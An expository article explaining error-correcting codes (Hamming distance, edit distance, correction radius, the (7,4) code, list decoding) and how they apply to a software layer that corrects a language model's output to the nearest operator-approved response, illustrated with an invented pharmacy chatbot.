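# Nearest-codeword decoding as a model for correcting a language model's output to an approved set

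## Codewords, distance and the question about language models

Nearest-codeword decoding is a method for repairing damaged messages. The sender and receiver agree in advance on a list of permitted strings, called codewords. When a damaged string arrives, the receiver replaces it with the closest codeword. If the codewords are far enough apart, this always recovers the right one as long as the number of errors stays below a limit that can be calculated from the list. The method belongs to coding theory, which developed around telephone networks and the first computers in the late 1940s. Engineers now use error-correcting codes in computer memory, compact discs and radio links to space probes.

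A language model produces text piece by piece, predicting each piece from the text so far. When banks, clinics or public offices use such models to answer customers, some of the answers will be wrong. Suppose an operator has vetted a set of responses in advance, called the approved set, and the model should give one of them in reply to a query but produces something else. How wrong can that output be and still let software recover the approved answer? The same question has an exact numerical answer for codewords, but for approved responses the answer depends heavily on how one measures the distance between two texts.

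### Codes, codewords and balls

An alphabet, usually written Σ, is a finite set of symbols, such as 0 and 1, or letters, spaces and punctuation marks. A string is a finite sequence of symbols, and Σⁿ is the set of all strings of length n. A code C is any subset of Σⁿ, and its members are called codewords. Guruswami (2010), in *Introduction to Coding Theory*, points out that a code may have no structure, in which case the only way to describe it is to list all its codewords. Most codes in practical use have structure because it makes them quicker to decode.

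The three-fold repetition code is one of the simplest codes. The sender transmits each binary digit three times, so 0 becomes 000 and 1 becomes 111. Of the eight binary strings of length three, only these two are codewords. The string that arrives is called the received word. If it is 010, the receiver knows that an error occurred in transmission, because 010 is not a codeword.

The Hamming distance between two strings of equal length, D(x, y), is the number of positions in which they differ. It is named after the mathematician Richard Hamming. For example, D(000, 010) = 1 and D(000, 111) = 3. The distance doesn't depend on where the differences fall or, in an alphabet of more than two symbols, on which wrong symbol has replaced the right one. It does depend on the choice of alphabet, so a wrong word in a sentence counts as one error if the symbols are words but may count as six if they are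 letters.

A ball of radius r around a string x is the set of all strings within distance r of x:

B(x, r) = { y in Σⁿ : D(x, y) ≤ r }.

The ball of radius 1 around 000 contains 000, 100, 010 and 001. The ball of radius 1 around 111 contains 111, 011, 101 and 110. The two balls share no strings, and together they happen to contain all eight three-bit strings.

The minimum distance d of a code is the smallest distance between two different codewords:

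d = min { D(c, c′) : c and c′ in C, c ≠ c′ }.

The repetition code has only one pair of codewords, 000 and 111, so d = 3. A decoder is a rule that assigns a codeword to each received word, and nearest-codeword decoding assigns the closest. The received word 010 is at distance 1 from 000 and distance 2 from 111, so this rule returns 000, as would a majority vote among the three digits. The correction radius t is the largest number of errors that the rule always corrects. It equals (d−1)/2 rounded down, which is 1 here.

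### The metric axioms

We can safely use the word "closest" for strings only if the distance between them behaves like distance between physical places. Mathematicians call a distance function a metric when it satisfies the following conditions for all x, y and z.

- Identity: D(x, y) = 0 if and only if x = y, and otherwise D(x, y) > 0. Two strings at no distance from each other are the same string.
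- Symmetry: D(x, y) = D(y, x). The way back is as long as the way there.
- Triangle inequality: D(x, z) ≤ D(x, y) + D(y, z). A detour through y is never shorter than the direct route.

Hamming (1950), in *Error Detecting and Error Correcting Codes*, noted that the number of positions where two words differ meets all the conditions for a metric. Identity and symmetry follow directly from the definition. The triangle inequality requires that d(x, z) ≤ d(x, y) + d(y, z). At any position where x and z differ, the symbol of y cannot equal both, so y differs there from x, z or both, and the right-hand side counts that position at least once. For example, the distance from 000 to 010 is 1 and from 010 to 111 is 2, which add up to 3, the distance from 000 to 111.

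Hamming also described the strings geometrically. The eight binary strings of length three are the corners of a cube. Neighbouring corners differ in one digit, and the distance between two corners is the smallest number of edges on a path between them. The codewords 000 and 111 are at opposite corners. For strings of length n, the cube has n dimensions and 2ⁿ corners, and distance is measured in the same way. Proofs about correction rely on the triangle inequality, which implies that a received word cannot be very close to two codewords that are far from each other.

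### Why text needs edit distance

Hamming distance compares strings of equal length, position by position. Written language does not keep to positions. Suppose the approved response is "Refunds take ten working days" and the model's output is "Refunds usually take ten working days". With words as symbols, and a blank added to the shorter sentence to make the lengths match, the comparison looks like this:

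| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approved response | Refunds | take | ten | working | days | (blank) |
| Model output | Refunds | usually | take | ten | working | days |

Only the first position matches. One inserted word shifts every later word by one place, so the sentences differ in five of six positions, even though any reader would call them nearly identical.

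Edit distance, the fewest insertions, deletions and substitutions of single symbols that turn one string into another, removes the problem. With words as symbols, the distance between these two sentences is 1, because they differ only by the insertion of "usually". With characters as symbols it is 8, for seven letters and a space. For strings of equal length, edit distance is never larger than Hamming distance, since substituting every mismatched symbol turns one string into the other.

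A computer finds the edit distance by solving the problem for the beginnings of the two strings and working up. Let E(i, j) be the edit distance between the first i symbols of x and the first j symbols of y. Turning i symbols into nothing takes i deletions, so E(i, 0) = i, and in the same way E(0, j) = j. For the rest,

E(i, j) = min { E(i−1, j) + 1, E(i, j−1) + 1, E(i−1, j−1) + s },

where s is 0 if the i-th symbol of x equals the j-th symbol of y, and 1 if not. The options inside the braces correspond to deleting a symbol, inserting one, and keeping or substituting one. The table has roughly as many cells as the product of the two lengths, so two answers of 200 words each take about 40,000 small steps.

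Edit distance is a metric too. It is zero only when the two strings are equal. It is symmetric because any list of edits that turns x into y can be reversed, swapping insertions and deletions, to turn y into x in the same number of edits. It also satisfies the triangle inequality. Edits that turn x into y, followed by edits that turn y into z, turn x into z, so the distance from x to z is at most the distance from x to y plus the distance from y to z.

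The Soviet mathematician Vladimir Levenshtein introduced edit distance in 1965, and many programmers know it as Levenshtein distance. The dictionary of algorithms published by NIST, the US standards institute, traces it to a paper on binary codes, so it was part of coding theory from the start. The Encyclopedia of Mathematics entry *Code with correction of deletions and insertions*, adapted from an article by Levenshtein, counts only insertions and deletions, so a substitution counts as two edits. Under that count, a code corrects s errors exactly when any two of its codewords are more than 2s apart, which is the same form as the condition for Hamming distance.

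### Embeddings and cosine similarity

Both distances work on the symbols alone. "Refunds take ten working days" and "You will have your money back within two weeks" have no word in common, although a customer would take much the same thing from either. To compare texts by what they are about, engineers use embeddings. An embedding is a vector, that is, a list of numbers, which a trained model computes from a text in such a way that related texts tend to get nearby vectors. The usual comparison is cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two vectors u and v:

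cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖),

where u · v is the sum of the products of matching entries and ‖u‖ is the length of u. It equals 1 when the vectors point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions. For u = (3, 4) and v = (4, 3) it is 24/25, or 0.96. *Semantic Error Control Coding with Foundation Models for Future Communications* (2026), which concerns the use of such models in decoding damaged transmissions, proposes this kind of similarity as a check on whether a candidate message agrees with its context.

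Cosine similarity is not a distance, since it grows as texts become more alike. Subtracting it from 1 reverses the scale, but the result is not a metric because it can violate the triangle inequality. For three vectors in a plane at 0, 45 and 90 degrees, 1 − cos is about 0.29 for each neighbouring pair and 1 for the outer pair, so the two smaller values add up to only about 0.59. The angle between vectors does obey the triangle inequality, but two different texts may still be at distance zero because they may receive the same vector. How closely the vectors follow meaning has to be tested by experiment.

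### Hamming's lost weekends

Hamming worked at Bell Telephone Laboratories, which had built computers out of relays, or electrically operated switches. The two Model 5 machines it made for the army's Aberdeen Proving Grounds had 8,900 relays between them. Hamming's 1950 paper reported two or three relay failures a day, about one in every two to three million operations, though some popular accounts attribute the errors to punched-card readers. The circuits could detect a failure. In the lecture *Error Correcting Codes*, Hamming (1995) recalled that the machine would then try the step up to three times before dropping the problem and going on to the next one. An operator could step in during the week, but the machine ran unattended at weekends, and on two Mondays in a row Hamming came in to find no answers. The IEEE Computer Society's biography *Richard Wesley Hamming* dates the episode to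 1947.

Hamming wanted to know why a machine that could detect an error could not also locate it. Locating an error in binary digits is enough to correct it, because a wrong digit has only one alternative. One already obvious solution was to build three computers and let them vote, as Hamming (1982) wrote in a commentary on the paper *Error detecting and error correcting codes*. This is the repetition code in hardware, and it is expensive. Hamming looked for something cheaper and found, among other codes, one that protects four digits against any single error by adding three more, where repetition would add eight. Hamming estimated that the work took about three months and that patents then delayed the paper by more than two years, until April 1950.

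Two years earlier Claude Shannon, a colleague at Bell, had founded information theory by treating noise as a random process with known probabilities. Guruswami contrasts Shannon's approach, which suits random errors, with Hamming's, which suits the worst case, in which an opponent may choose which symbols to corrupt. The question about language models fits Hamming's approach because it concerns a guarantee that covers every error up to some size, including deliberate ones.

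### The proposed correspondence

Applying the coding problem to a deployed language model requires a counterpart for each part of the problem. The decoder's counterpart is a correction layer, which is software between the model and the user that compares the model's output with the approved set and sends the user the nearest member.

| In coding theory | With a language model |
|---|---|
| Code | The approved set |
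| Codeword that the sender transmitted | The approved response that the model should have given |
| Channel noise | Whatever made the output go wrong, such as chance in sampling, a misleading document or a hostile prompt |
| Received word | The model's output |
| Hamming distance | Edit distance, or a comparison of embeddings |
| Decoder | The correction layer |

Suppose the approved set holds "Refunds take ten working days" and "Returns need a printed label", and the output is again "Refunds usually take ten working days". The output is one word edit from the first response and six from the second, which shares no words with it, so the correction layer sends the first. If the software could only detect a bad answer, the operator would have to block it, much as the relay computer dropped a problem and left Hamming without a result on Monday morning.

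*SERC* (2026), a method for correcting answers that a model composes with the help of retrieved documents, already uses part of this mapping. It treats the model as the noisy channel and the correction method as the decoder. The codeword is an ideal answer built only from true facts, the noise is hallucinations (false statements that the model presents as fact), and the corrupted word is the actual output. The decoder in *SERC* tries to reconstruct the ideal answer, whereas an approved response is an entry on a finite list that somebody has read and signed off. *SERC* also separates the message, meaning the facts, from the sentence that expresses them, so one message can have several acceptable wordings, unlike in the repetition code, where each message has exactly one codeword.

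## Why a code corrects up to (d−1)/2 errors, and what happens beyond that

The three-fold repetition code corrects one error because its two balls of radius 1 share no string. A similar argument works for every code. Let c be the transmitted codeword and y the received word. If y differs from c in fewer than d/2 positions, then y is closer to c than to any other codeword, so nearest-codeword decoding returns c.

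### The proof

If the claim were false, some other codeword c′ would be at least as close to y as c is, and the following would hold.

1. D(c, y) < d/2, because fewer than d/2 errors occurred.
2. D(c′, y) ≤ D(c, y), by the supposition, so D(c′, y) < d/2 as well.
3. D(c, c′) ≤ D(c, y) + D(y, c′), by the triangle inequality.
4. D(y, c′) = D(c′, y), by symmetry.
5. Therefore D(c, c′) < d/2 + d/2 = d.

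But c and c′ are different codewords, so D(c, c′) is at least d, the smallest distance between any two codewords. The supposition is therefore false, and c is the only closest codeword. Guruswami, Rudra and Sudan (2026) prove the result in much the same way in *Essential Coding Theory*.

Hamming distances are whole numbers, so "fewer than d/2" errors means at most (d−1)/2, rounded down. This limit is the correction radius t. For example, t = 3 for both d = 7 and d = 8.

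The proof works for any collection of objects with a symmetric distance that obeys the triangle inequality. It doesn't depend on strings, alphabets or positions, or on what caused the errors. If the distances are not whole numbers, the condition is that the error is smaller than d/2. The distance doesn't need to satisfy the identity condition, as long as d is greater than zero.

### Why no decoder can guarantee more

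A cleverer rule than "pick the nearest" cannot raise the limit. For odd d, we can see this by starting at one codeword and moving slightly more than halfway to another that is exactly d away. UCSD's lecture handout *Hamming Metric and the Minimum Distance* (2021) does this for d = 5, where t = 2. If the two codewords are 0000000 and 1111100, and errors hit the first three digits of a transmitted 0000000, the received word is 1110000. This is three steps from the transmitted codeword and only two from the other, so nearest-codeword decoding miscorrects it to 1111100.

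A decoder could return 0000000 for 1110000, but it would then fail whenever the sender transmits 1111100 and two errors produce the same string. In general, changing t+1 of the d positions where two codewords differ gives a string at distance t+1 from one codeword and t from the other. A decoder can give only one answer for that string, so one that corrects every pattern of t errors must get this pattern of t+1 errors wrong.

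When d is even, a received word can lie exactly halfway between two codewords, d/2 from each. Guruswami and colleagues give the example of a parity code, which adds a fifth digit to every four so that the number of 1s is even. Its minimum distance is 2. The received word 10000 is one error away from both 00000 and 10001, so the decoder has no reason to prefer either. A code with an even minimum distance therefore corrects no more errors than one whose minimum distance is one less, but its decoder can recognise the tie and abstain.

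This argument works only if the halfway string is a possible received word. In Hamming space it always is, since every string of length n is allowed. Edit distance also allows a halfway string, because one can stop partway through a shortest list of edits. In a space with gaps between the codewords, there might be no such point, and a decoder could then correct more than t errors.

Even in Hamming space, many patterns of more than t errors still decode correctly, because success beyond t depends on where the errors fall. If the three errors in the example hit the last three digits instead, the received word is 0000111, which is three steps from 0000000 and six from 1111100.

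### The Hamming (7,4) code

Hamming's code, which adds three check digits to four binary message digits, shows what happens when there are more than t errors and the balls leave no space between them. Hamming numbered the positions 1 to 7, put the message in positions 3, 5, 6 and 7, and used positions 1, 2 and 4 for checks. Each check digit makes the number of 1s even across a set of four positions. The message digits can take any values, so there are 2⁴ = 16 codewords.

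Take the message 1100, which is 12 in binary. Its codeword is 0111100. If the fifth digit flips in transmission, the received word is 0111000, and the receiver repeats the checks:

| Check | Positions covered | Digits received there | Number of 1s | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1, 3, 5, 7 | 0, 1, 0, 0 | odd | 1 (fails) |
| Second | 2, 3, 6, 7 | 1, 1, 0, 0 | even | 0 (passes) |
| Third | 4, 5, 6, 7 | 1, 0, 0, 0 | odd | 1 (fails) |

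Read from the bottom up, the results are 101, which is 5 in binary, so the fifth digit is wrong. The results give the position of a single error because the first check covers every position whose number ends in 1 when written in binary, the second covers those with a 1 in the next place, and the third covers those with a 1 in the place after that.

The same design determines the minimum distance. Changing one digit of a codeword always breaks a check. Changing two digits does too, because their positions have different binary numbers, so at least one check covers one position but not the other. Two distinct codewords must therefore differ in at least three places. The codewords 0000000 and 1110000 differ in exactly three, so d = 3 and t = 1.

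Each ball of radius 1 contains its codeword and the seven strings that differ from it in one digit, eight strings in all. The balls don't overlap, so the 16 balls together contain 16 × 8 = 128 strings, which is all 2⁷ binary strings of length seven. So every received word is either a codeword or one digit away from exactly one codeword.

If two digits flip, the received word is at distance 2 from the transmitted codeword, outside its ball. It isn't a codeword, since codewords are at least three apart, so it must lie in the ball of some other codeword, and the decoder returns that one. This happens for all 21 pairs of positions. For instance, if the fourth and fifth digits of 0111100 flip, the received word is 0110000. Only the first check fails, so the decoder flips position 1, which was correct, and returns 1110000. The receiver reads 8 instead of 12, and the checks give the same results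 as they would after a single error in a transmitted 8.

The received word had two wrong digits, and decoding increased that to three. With two errors in a seven-digit word, this decoder always returns a wrong codeword, and the receiver gets no warning.

Hamming fixed this by adding an eighth digit that makes the number of 1s in the whole word even, which raises the minimum distance to 4. A single error makes this overall check fail. Two errors leave it satisfied but make at least one of the other checks fail, so the receiver can detect a double error and leave it uncorrected. Each ball of radius 1 now contains nine strings, and together the balls cover 144 of the 256 possible strings. The decoder abstains on exactly the other 112.

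### Detecting errors and abstaining

A decoder that only detects errors can handle more of them than one that must also correct them. It checks whether the received word is a codeword. Fewer than d errors cannot turn one codeword into another, so any pattern of 1 to d−1 errors produces a word outside the code and is detected. With d errors, detection is no longer guaranteed, because the result may be another codeword.

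Detecting errors is enough if the receiver can ask for the data again. Guruswami and colleagues point out that the internet mainly works this way, with a checksum that is terrible for correcting errors. Asking a Mars rover to resend a picture is impractical, so links to space probes use codes that correct errors.

A decoder can also do some of each. It corrects when a codeword lies within distance t of the received word, and abstains otherwise. Here t may be smaller than the largest radius that the code allows. If the decoder is to correct every pattern of up to t errors and detect every pattern of up to s errors, where s is at least t, the code needs

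d ≥ t + s + 1.

This again follows from the triangle inequality. Suppose that more than t but at most s errors occur, and that the received word falls within t of a wrong codeword. Then the wrong codeword and the transmitted one are at most s + t apart, which is impossible because s + t is less than d. So the received word lies outside every ball and the decoder abstains. The condition d > t + s is also necessary. If d were only t + s, a string could lie t steps from one codeword and s steps from another, and the decoder would have to correct it if the first had been sent but abstain if the second had.

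Sometimes the receiver already knows which symbols are unreliable, for example because part of a signal was missing. Coding theorists call such a position an erasure. A code can handle t errors at unknown places together with e erasures if

2t + e < d.

Deleting the e erased positions from every codeword removes at most e of the differences between any two codewords, so the shortened codewords are still at least d − e apart. The decoder can then correct t errors in the remaining positions if 2t is less than d − e. Correcting an error requires twice as much distance as filling in an erasure because the decoder has to find the error first.

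For a code with d = 7, the formulas allow these combinations:

| Errors corrected, t | Errors detected, up to s | Erasures tolerated along with t errors, e |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 0 |
| 2 | 4 | 2 |
| 1 | 5 | 4 |
| 0 | 6 | 6 |

The detection and erasure columns are alternatives, so the second row does not promise to detect four errors while also tolerating two erasures.

The seven-fold repetition code, with codewords 0000000 and 1111111, has d = 7. Suppose the received word is 0000111. A decoder set to correct up to t = 3 errors returns 0000000, which is a miscorrection if the sender transmitted 1111111 and four errors occurred. A decoder set to t = 2 finds no codeword within two steps and abstains. This avoids the miscorrection, but it also misses the correct answer if the sender transmitted 0000000 and only three errors occurred. With erasures, the receiver might get ????001, where each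 question mark is an unreadable digit. If at most one of the three readable digits is wrong, the sender transmitted 0000000.

Even a decoder that can abstain may miscorrect. With t = 2 and s = 4, this may happen after five errors, since five errors in 1111111 leave a string only two steps from 0000000. A smaller correction radius increases the number of errors needed for a miscorrection, but cannot rule one out.

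### The sphere-packing bound

It would be convenient to have many codewords and a large distance between them, but the space has only so many strings. In an alphabet of q symbols, the number of strings at distance exactly i from a codeword is C(n, i)(q−1)ⁱ. Here C(n, i) counts the ways to choose the i wrong positions, and each wrong position can hold any of q−1 wrong symbols. A ball of radius t therefore contains

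V = C(n, 0) + C(n, 1)(q−1) + … + C(n, t)(q−1)ᵗ

strings. If the code corrects t errors, the balls around its M codewords don't overlap, so together they contain M × V strings, and this can't exceed the total:

M × V ≤ qⁿ.

This is the sphere-packing bound, also known as the Hamming bound. For binary strings of length seven and t = 1, V is 8 and M is at most 16, which the (7,4) code reaches. For t = 2, V is 1 + 7 + 21 = 29, and 128/29 is about 4.4, so the bound allows four codewords. Hamming found by trial and error that the true maximum is two, down from 16 for t = 1. The maximum can fall below the bound because the balls usually leave gaps between them.

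A code is called perfect if its balls fill the whole space, which means a full-radius decoder can never abstain. Perfect codes are rare. Apart from trivial cases, such as repeating a binary digit an odd number of times, every perfect code over the usual alphabets has the same length, size and distance as either a Hamming code or one of two codes found by Marcel Golay.

In long codes, the gaps between balls can take up nearly the whole space. Consider a binary code with words of 1,000 digits, 2⁵⁰⁰ codewords and a minimum distance of 100. Such codes exist and correct any 49 errors, yet their balls of radius 49 together contain fewer than one string in 2²⁰⁰. A decoder that corrects only within t would abstain on almost every random string. Guruswami, Rudra and Sudan (2023), in a longer draft of *Essential Coding Theory*, note that most strings outside the balls still have a single closest codeword.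 The guarantee has to exclude these strings because a comparatively small number of others lie between two codewords.

### Worst-case errors and random errors

Those in-between strings matter a great deal in Hamming's worst-case model, where an opponent may choose the errors, but very little in Shannon's model, where errors are random. In the simplest form of Shannon's model, the binary symmetric channel, each digit flips independently with the same probability p.

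In that channel the nearest codeword is also the most probable one, provided that p is below one half and the sender uses all codewords equally often. Lecture notes from the University of Nottingham derive this from the probability of receiving y when the sender transmitted c:

P(y given c) = pᴰ(1−p)ⁿ⁻ᴰ = (1−p)ⁿ × (p/(1−p))ᴰ, with D = D(c, y).

Since p/(1−p) is less than 1, the probability falls as the distance grows. At p = 0.01, each additional differing digit makes a codeword 99 times less likely. The nearest codeword may not be the most likely one if some codewords are much more common than others, or if errors come in clusters, as when a scratch on a disc damages many neighbouring digits.

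Assuming the same 1% error rate, the (7,4) code decodes a word correctly if at most one of its seven digits is wrong, which has probability 0.99⁷ + 7 × 0.01 × 0.99⁶, or about 0.998. Decoding therefore fails about once in 490 words, while a four-digit message sent without check digits would be damaged about once in 25. But an opponent who can flip two digits in each word makes the same decoder fail every time.

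The number of errors a code can correct also depends on assumptions about the errors that lie between the two models. Guruswami and colleagues take a code that repeats each of four digits three times. Its minimum distance is 3, so it corrects one worst-case error. If the channel damages at most one of the three copies of each digit, a majority vote among the copies corrects up to four errors.

Long codes over large alphabets can correct about twice as many random errors as worst-case errors. The rate R of a code is the share of its symbols that carry the message. No code of rate R can guarantee to correct worst-case errors in more than about (1−R)/2 of its symbols. If the errors are random, suitable codes can correct them in close to 1−R of the symbols, with a probability of failure that shrinks as the codewords get longer. At R = 1/2, that is a quarter of the symbols in the worst case and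 nearly half when errors are random. The limits differ because an opponent can choose errors that turn a codeword into a string between two codewords, which random errors seldom do.

### List decoding

A decoder can handle more than t errors, even in the worst case, if it may return more than one codeword. A list decoder uses a radius r larger than t and returns every codeword within distance r of the received word. If at most r errors occurred, the list contains the transmitted codeword. A code is useful for list decoding when this list is always short.

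The (7,4) code again gives a small example. In the case above, the sender transmitted 0111100, the codeword for 12, and the received word was 0110000. A list decoder with radius 2 returns four codewords:

| Codeword | Message | Distance from 0110000 |
|---|---|---|
| 1110000 | 8 | 1 |
| 0000000 | 0 | 2 |
| 0110011 | 11 | 2 |
| 0111100 | 12 | 2 |

The candidates now include the right answer, which the ordinary decoder missed, but distance alone doesn't identify it. On a channel with a 1% error rate, 8 would have a probability of about 97%, and 12 only about 1%. The receiver needs other information to choose, for instance that the message must be a number above 11. Choosing from a list of four requires two bits of such information, and choosing from a list of L requires log₂ L bits.

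People used meaning to choose among candidate codewords before the theory of error-correcting codes existed. Error Correction Zoo, an online catalogue of codes, describes tables for telegraph codes that listed the codewords that might have been sent when a garbled one arrived. For the received group ZNBAB, the table listed five, and the recipient chose between them by the meaning of the decoded text.

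Elias (1957) formalized the idea in *List Decoding for Noisy Channels*. The receiver lists L messages, and decoding succeeds if the right one is among them. For random errors, Elias found that almost all codes perform nearly as well as the best code when the list is long enough. Ordinary decoding can fail because of unusually heavy noise or because of "unavoidable weak spots in the code", such as codewords that happen to lie close together. With a list, the remaining failures come from the heavy noise.

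Guruswami and colleagues describe two ways to get a single message from a list: prune the list with outside information, as in the telegraph tables, or abstain whenever it contains more than one codeword. For codes over large alphabets, the second method corrects most patterns of errors well beyond t, because the list then usually has only one entry. However, the decoder may abstain on some words with t or fewer errors, if a second codeword lies within r. With the list above, for example, it would abstain even if the sender had transmitted 1110000 and only one digit had flipped.

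Researchers have studied for decades how far the radius can grow while the list stays manageable, especially for Reed–Solomon codes. These codes use the message as the coefficients of a polynomial and transmit the polynomial's values at many points. For a code of rate R, ordinary decoding corrects errors in up to a fraction (1−R)/2 of the symbols. List-decoding algorithms from the 1990s reach 1−√R, known as the Johnson radius, and the theoretical limit, or list-decoding capacity, is 1−R. For R = 1/4, these fractions are 37.5%, 50% and 75%.

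In March 2026, finding specific evaluation points that allow efficient decoding up to capacity was still an open problem, according to the book-length survey *Advances in List Decoding of Polynomial Codes* (2026). By September, *Algorithmic List Decoding of Reed-Solomon Codes up to Capacity* (2026) had given an efficient algorithm that approaches capacity for every choice of points when the arithmetic is done modulo a prime. *Combinatorial limitations of list-decoding Reed-Solomon codes* (2026) credits Brakensiek, Chen, Putterman, Zhang and Zheng with a result of this kind, which requires the prime to be large enough relative to the code's length and bounds the list size by a polynomial in the prime. The choice of arithmetic matters, since *Superpolynomial Lists for Reed-Solomon Codes over Binary Extension Fields* (2026) reports lists that grow faster than any polynomial when the alphabet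 size is a power of two. These advances double the share of worst-case errors that a decoder can handle, but they guarantee only a list containing the right codeword, so t remains the limit for guaranteeing a single answer.

### The premises of the guarantee

The guarantee that nearest-codeword decoding corrects every pattern of up to t errors needs five premises.

1. **The code is fixed, and the decoder knows it.** The minimum distance is a property of the complete list of codewords, and a single addition can ruin it. The seven-fold repetition code has d = 7 and corrects three errors. If somebody adds 0000011 as a third codeword, d drops to 2 and the code can no longer guarantee to correct even one.

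2. **The sender really transmitted a codeword, and it is the one the receiver should recover.** The proof starts from c and shows that the decoder returns to it. If the sender transmitted a string outside the code, nearest-codeword decoding still produces a codeword, but there is no intended codeword for it to match. The received word need not reveal this. With the (7,4) code, every string of seven digits decodes to something.

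3. **The distance is a true metric.** Symmetry and the triangle inequality carry the proof, and a measure that lacks the triangle inequality can break the guarantee. Take 1 minus cosine similarity, with two codewords represented by vectors at 0 and 90 degrees. They are 1 apart, so errors smaller than 0.5 ought to be safe. A received vector at 50 degrees is about 0.36 from the first codeword, well within that limit, but only about 0.23 from the second. If the sender transmitted the first, the decoder returns the wrong one.

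4. **The number of errors has a known bound, counted in the same metric.** No code corrects an unlimited number of errors, and the received word doesn't reveal how many occurred, so the bound has to come from knowledge of the channel. The unit of counting matters as well. If 0101010 loses its first digit and gains a 0 at the end, it becomes 1010100. That is two edits but six Hamming errors, so a code that corrects three errors in Hamming distance gives no guarantee here.

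5. **The codewords are far apart.** To correct t errors, every pair must be at least 2t + 1 apart. The closest pair sets the limit for the whole code, so two codewords that differ in a single symbol reduce t to zero even if all the others are hundreds of symbols apart.

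## Does the theorem hold for a set of approved responses?

As mathematics, it does. The proof for codewords carries over to any collection of texts with a symmetric distance that obeys the triangle inequality. Let A be the approved set and d its minimum distance. Let a be the approved response that the model should have given, and y the text that it actually produced. If

D(y, a) < d/2,

then a is closer to y than any other approved response is, and the correction layer returns a.

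In some spaces a decoder can correct errors larger than this. Firer (2019), in *Alternative Metrics*, distinguishes the minimum distance d from the packing radius, which is the largest radius at which the balls around the codewords do not overlap. In every metric, the packing radius determines how many errors a decoder can correct. In Hamming distance it always equals (d−1)/2, rounded down, but in other metrics d may not determine it. *Canonical form of linear subspaces and coding invariants* (2017) notes that in some metrics, d gives only bounds on the packing radius, and that the exact value may be very hard to compute even for a code with two codewords.

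The usual formula holds for edit distance, so an operator can find the radius by comparing every pair of responses. For 1,000 responses of 200 words each, comparing all 499,500 pairs takes about 20 billion small steps, which an ordinary computer finishes in minutes.

The choice of metric is also an assumption about errors. *A Quantum Analog of Delsarte's Linear Programming Bounds* (2025) states that studying different metric spaces corresponds to studying error correction for different error models. An operator who chooses edit distance assumes that the model's likely mistakes change only a few words. Under that assumption, writing "cannot" for "can" is among the smallest possible errors, even though it reverses the meaning.

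### Landing in the approved set and recovering the right response

Suppose a pharmacy has approved six answers for its chatbot. All of them are invented for this example.

| Short name | Approved response | Words |
|---|---|---|
| Ibuprofen yes | You can take ibuprofen with this medicine | 7 |
| Ibuprofen no | You cannot take ibuprofen with this medicine | 7 |
| One tablet | Take one tablet twice a day with food | 8 |
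| Two tablets | Take two tablets twice a day with food | 8 |
| Ambulance | Call an ambulance now | 4 |
| Storage | Store the tablets below 25 degrees | 6 |

Projection always returns one of these six sentences, however far the model's output is from the list. This requires no minimum distance between the sentences and no limit on the number of errors. Projection is therefore enough for an operator whose only aim is to keep users from seeing unvetted sentences.

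The radius concerns whether the user gets the sentence that suits the question. Suppose a user asks how to store the tablets and the model writes "Sorry, no idea". If each word counts as one symbol, the edit distance between two texts that share no words is the length of the longer one. The output is 4 edits from "Call an ambulance now" and at least 6 from every other approved response, so the correction layer tells the user to call an ambulance. Outputs that resemble nothing on the list tend to be corrected to its shortest entries. A decoder that abstains beyond a fixed distance would avoid this particular mistake.

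Abstention doesn't prevent a harmful answer that exactly matches an approved response. Suppose a pharmacist approved "You can take ibuprofen with this medicine" as an answer about an antihistamine. A user who takes warfarin, a drug that prevents blood clots, asks whether they can take ibuprofen with it, and the model gives the same answer. Ibuprofen raises the risk of serious bleeding in people on warfarin, so the answer is dangerous. But its distance from the approved set is 0, so the correction layer leaves it unchanged.

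The operator therefore has to approve each response together with the prompt it answers. If A(x) is the set of responses approved for a prompt x, the correction layer should return the nearest member of A(x) rather than of the whole list. The minimum distance within A(x) cannot be smaller than in the whole list, because every pair of responses in A(x) is also in the list.

Using a separate approved set for each prompt makes the first premise, that the code is fixed and the decoder knows it, harder to satisfy. A single list satisfies it easily, provided that the operator recalculates d whenever somebody adds a response. With separate sets, the correction layer has to work out from the user's message which set applies. If it assigns the warfarin question to the antihistamine set, it will return a response from the wrong set even when it decodes correctly.

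The radius matters when the prompt x leaves several candidates in A(x) and some of them would be wrong for this user, because the system then relies on the model to choose. If every member of A(x) is a good answer to x, projection is enough. If A(x) has only one member, the correction layer returns it whatever the model wrote. Scripted chatbots come close to this case.

### Distances between the six answers

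Suppose that the prompt leaves all six answers as candidates. The edit distances between them, with words as symbols and ignoring capital letters, are:

| | Ibuprofen no | One tablet | Two tablets | Ambulance | Storage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ibuprofen yes | 1 | 8 | 8 | 7 | 7 |
| Ibuprofen no | | 8 | 8 | 7 | 7 |
| One tablet | | | 2 | 8 | 8 |
| Two tablets | | | | 8 | 7 |
| Ambulance | | | | | 6 |

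The two ibuprofen answers differ in one word, so d = 1. The correction radius, (d−1)/2, and the detection radius, d−1, are therefore both 0. If "can" turns into "cannot", the result is another approved response, so the correction layer passes it on without detecting the error.

Removing "Ibuprofen no" would raise d to 2. The layer could then detect any single wrong word but could not always correct it. For example, "Take one tablets twice a day with food" is one edit from both the single-dose and double-dose answers. Removing "Two tablets" as well would leave four answers with d = 6, so the layer could correct any two wrong words. But the pharmacy can't drop these answers, because some patients need to hear "no" and some need the larger dose.

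Some responses can be recovered from more errors than the minimum distance guarantees. The proof still works if we replace d with the distance from the intended response to its nearest neighbour. For "Call an ambulance now" that distance is 6, so the layer recovers it from any two word errors even with all six answers on the list. The layer can't guarantee recovery from even one word error for the answers where a mix-up would reverse the advice or double the dose.

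Dietterich and Bakiri (1995), in *Solving Multiclass Learning Problems via Error-Correcting Output Codes*, found the same pattern in codes whose symbols have a meaning. Their example describes each of the ten handwritten digits by six yes-or-no features, such as whether it contains a vertical line or a closed curve. The codewords for 4 and 5, 110000 and 110010, differ only in whether the digit has a curve open to the left. They explain that designers of such codes often add a feature just to tell two classes apart, and those two classes then differ in that feature alone. Similarly, two sentences with opposite meanings often differ only in the word "not".

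### Paraphrases and meaning classes

Approving more wordings can shrink the correction radius. If "Keep the tablets below 25 degrees" is added to the four answers with d = 6, it is one edit from "Store the tablets below 25 degrees", so d falls from 6 to 1 and the correction radius falls from 2 to 0. Yet the layer would do no harm by returning one of these sentences in place of the other.

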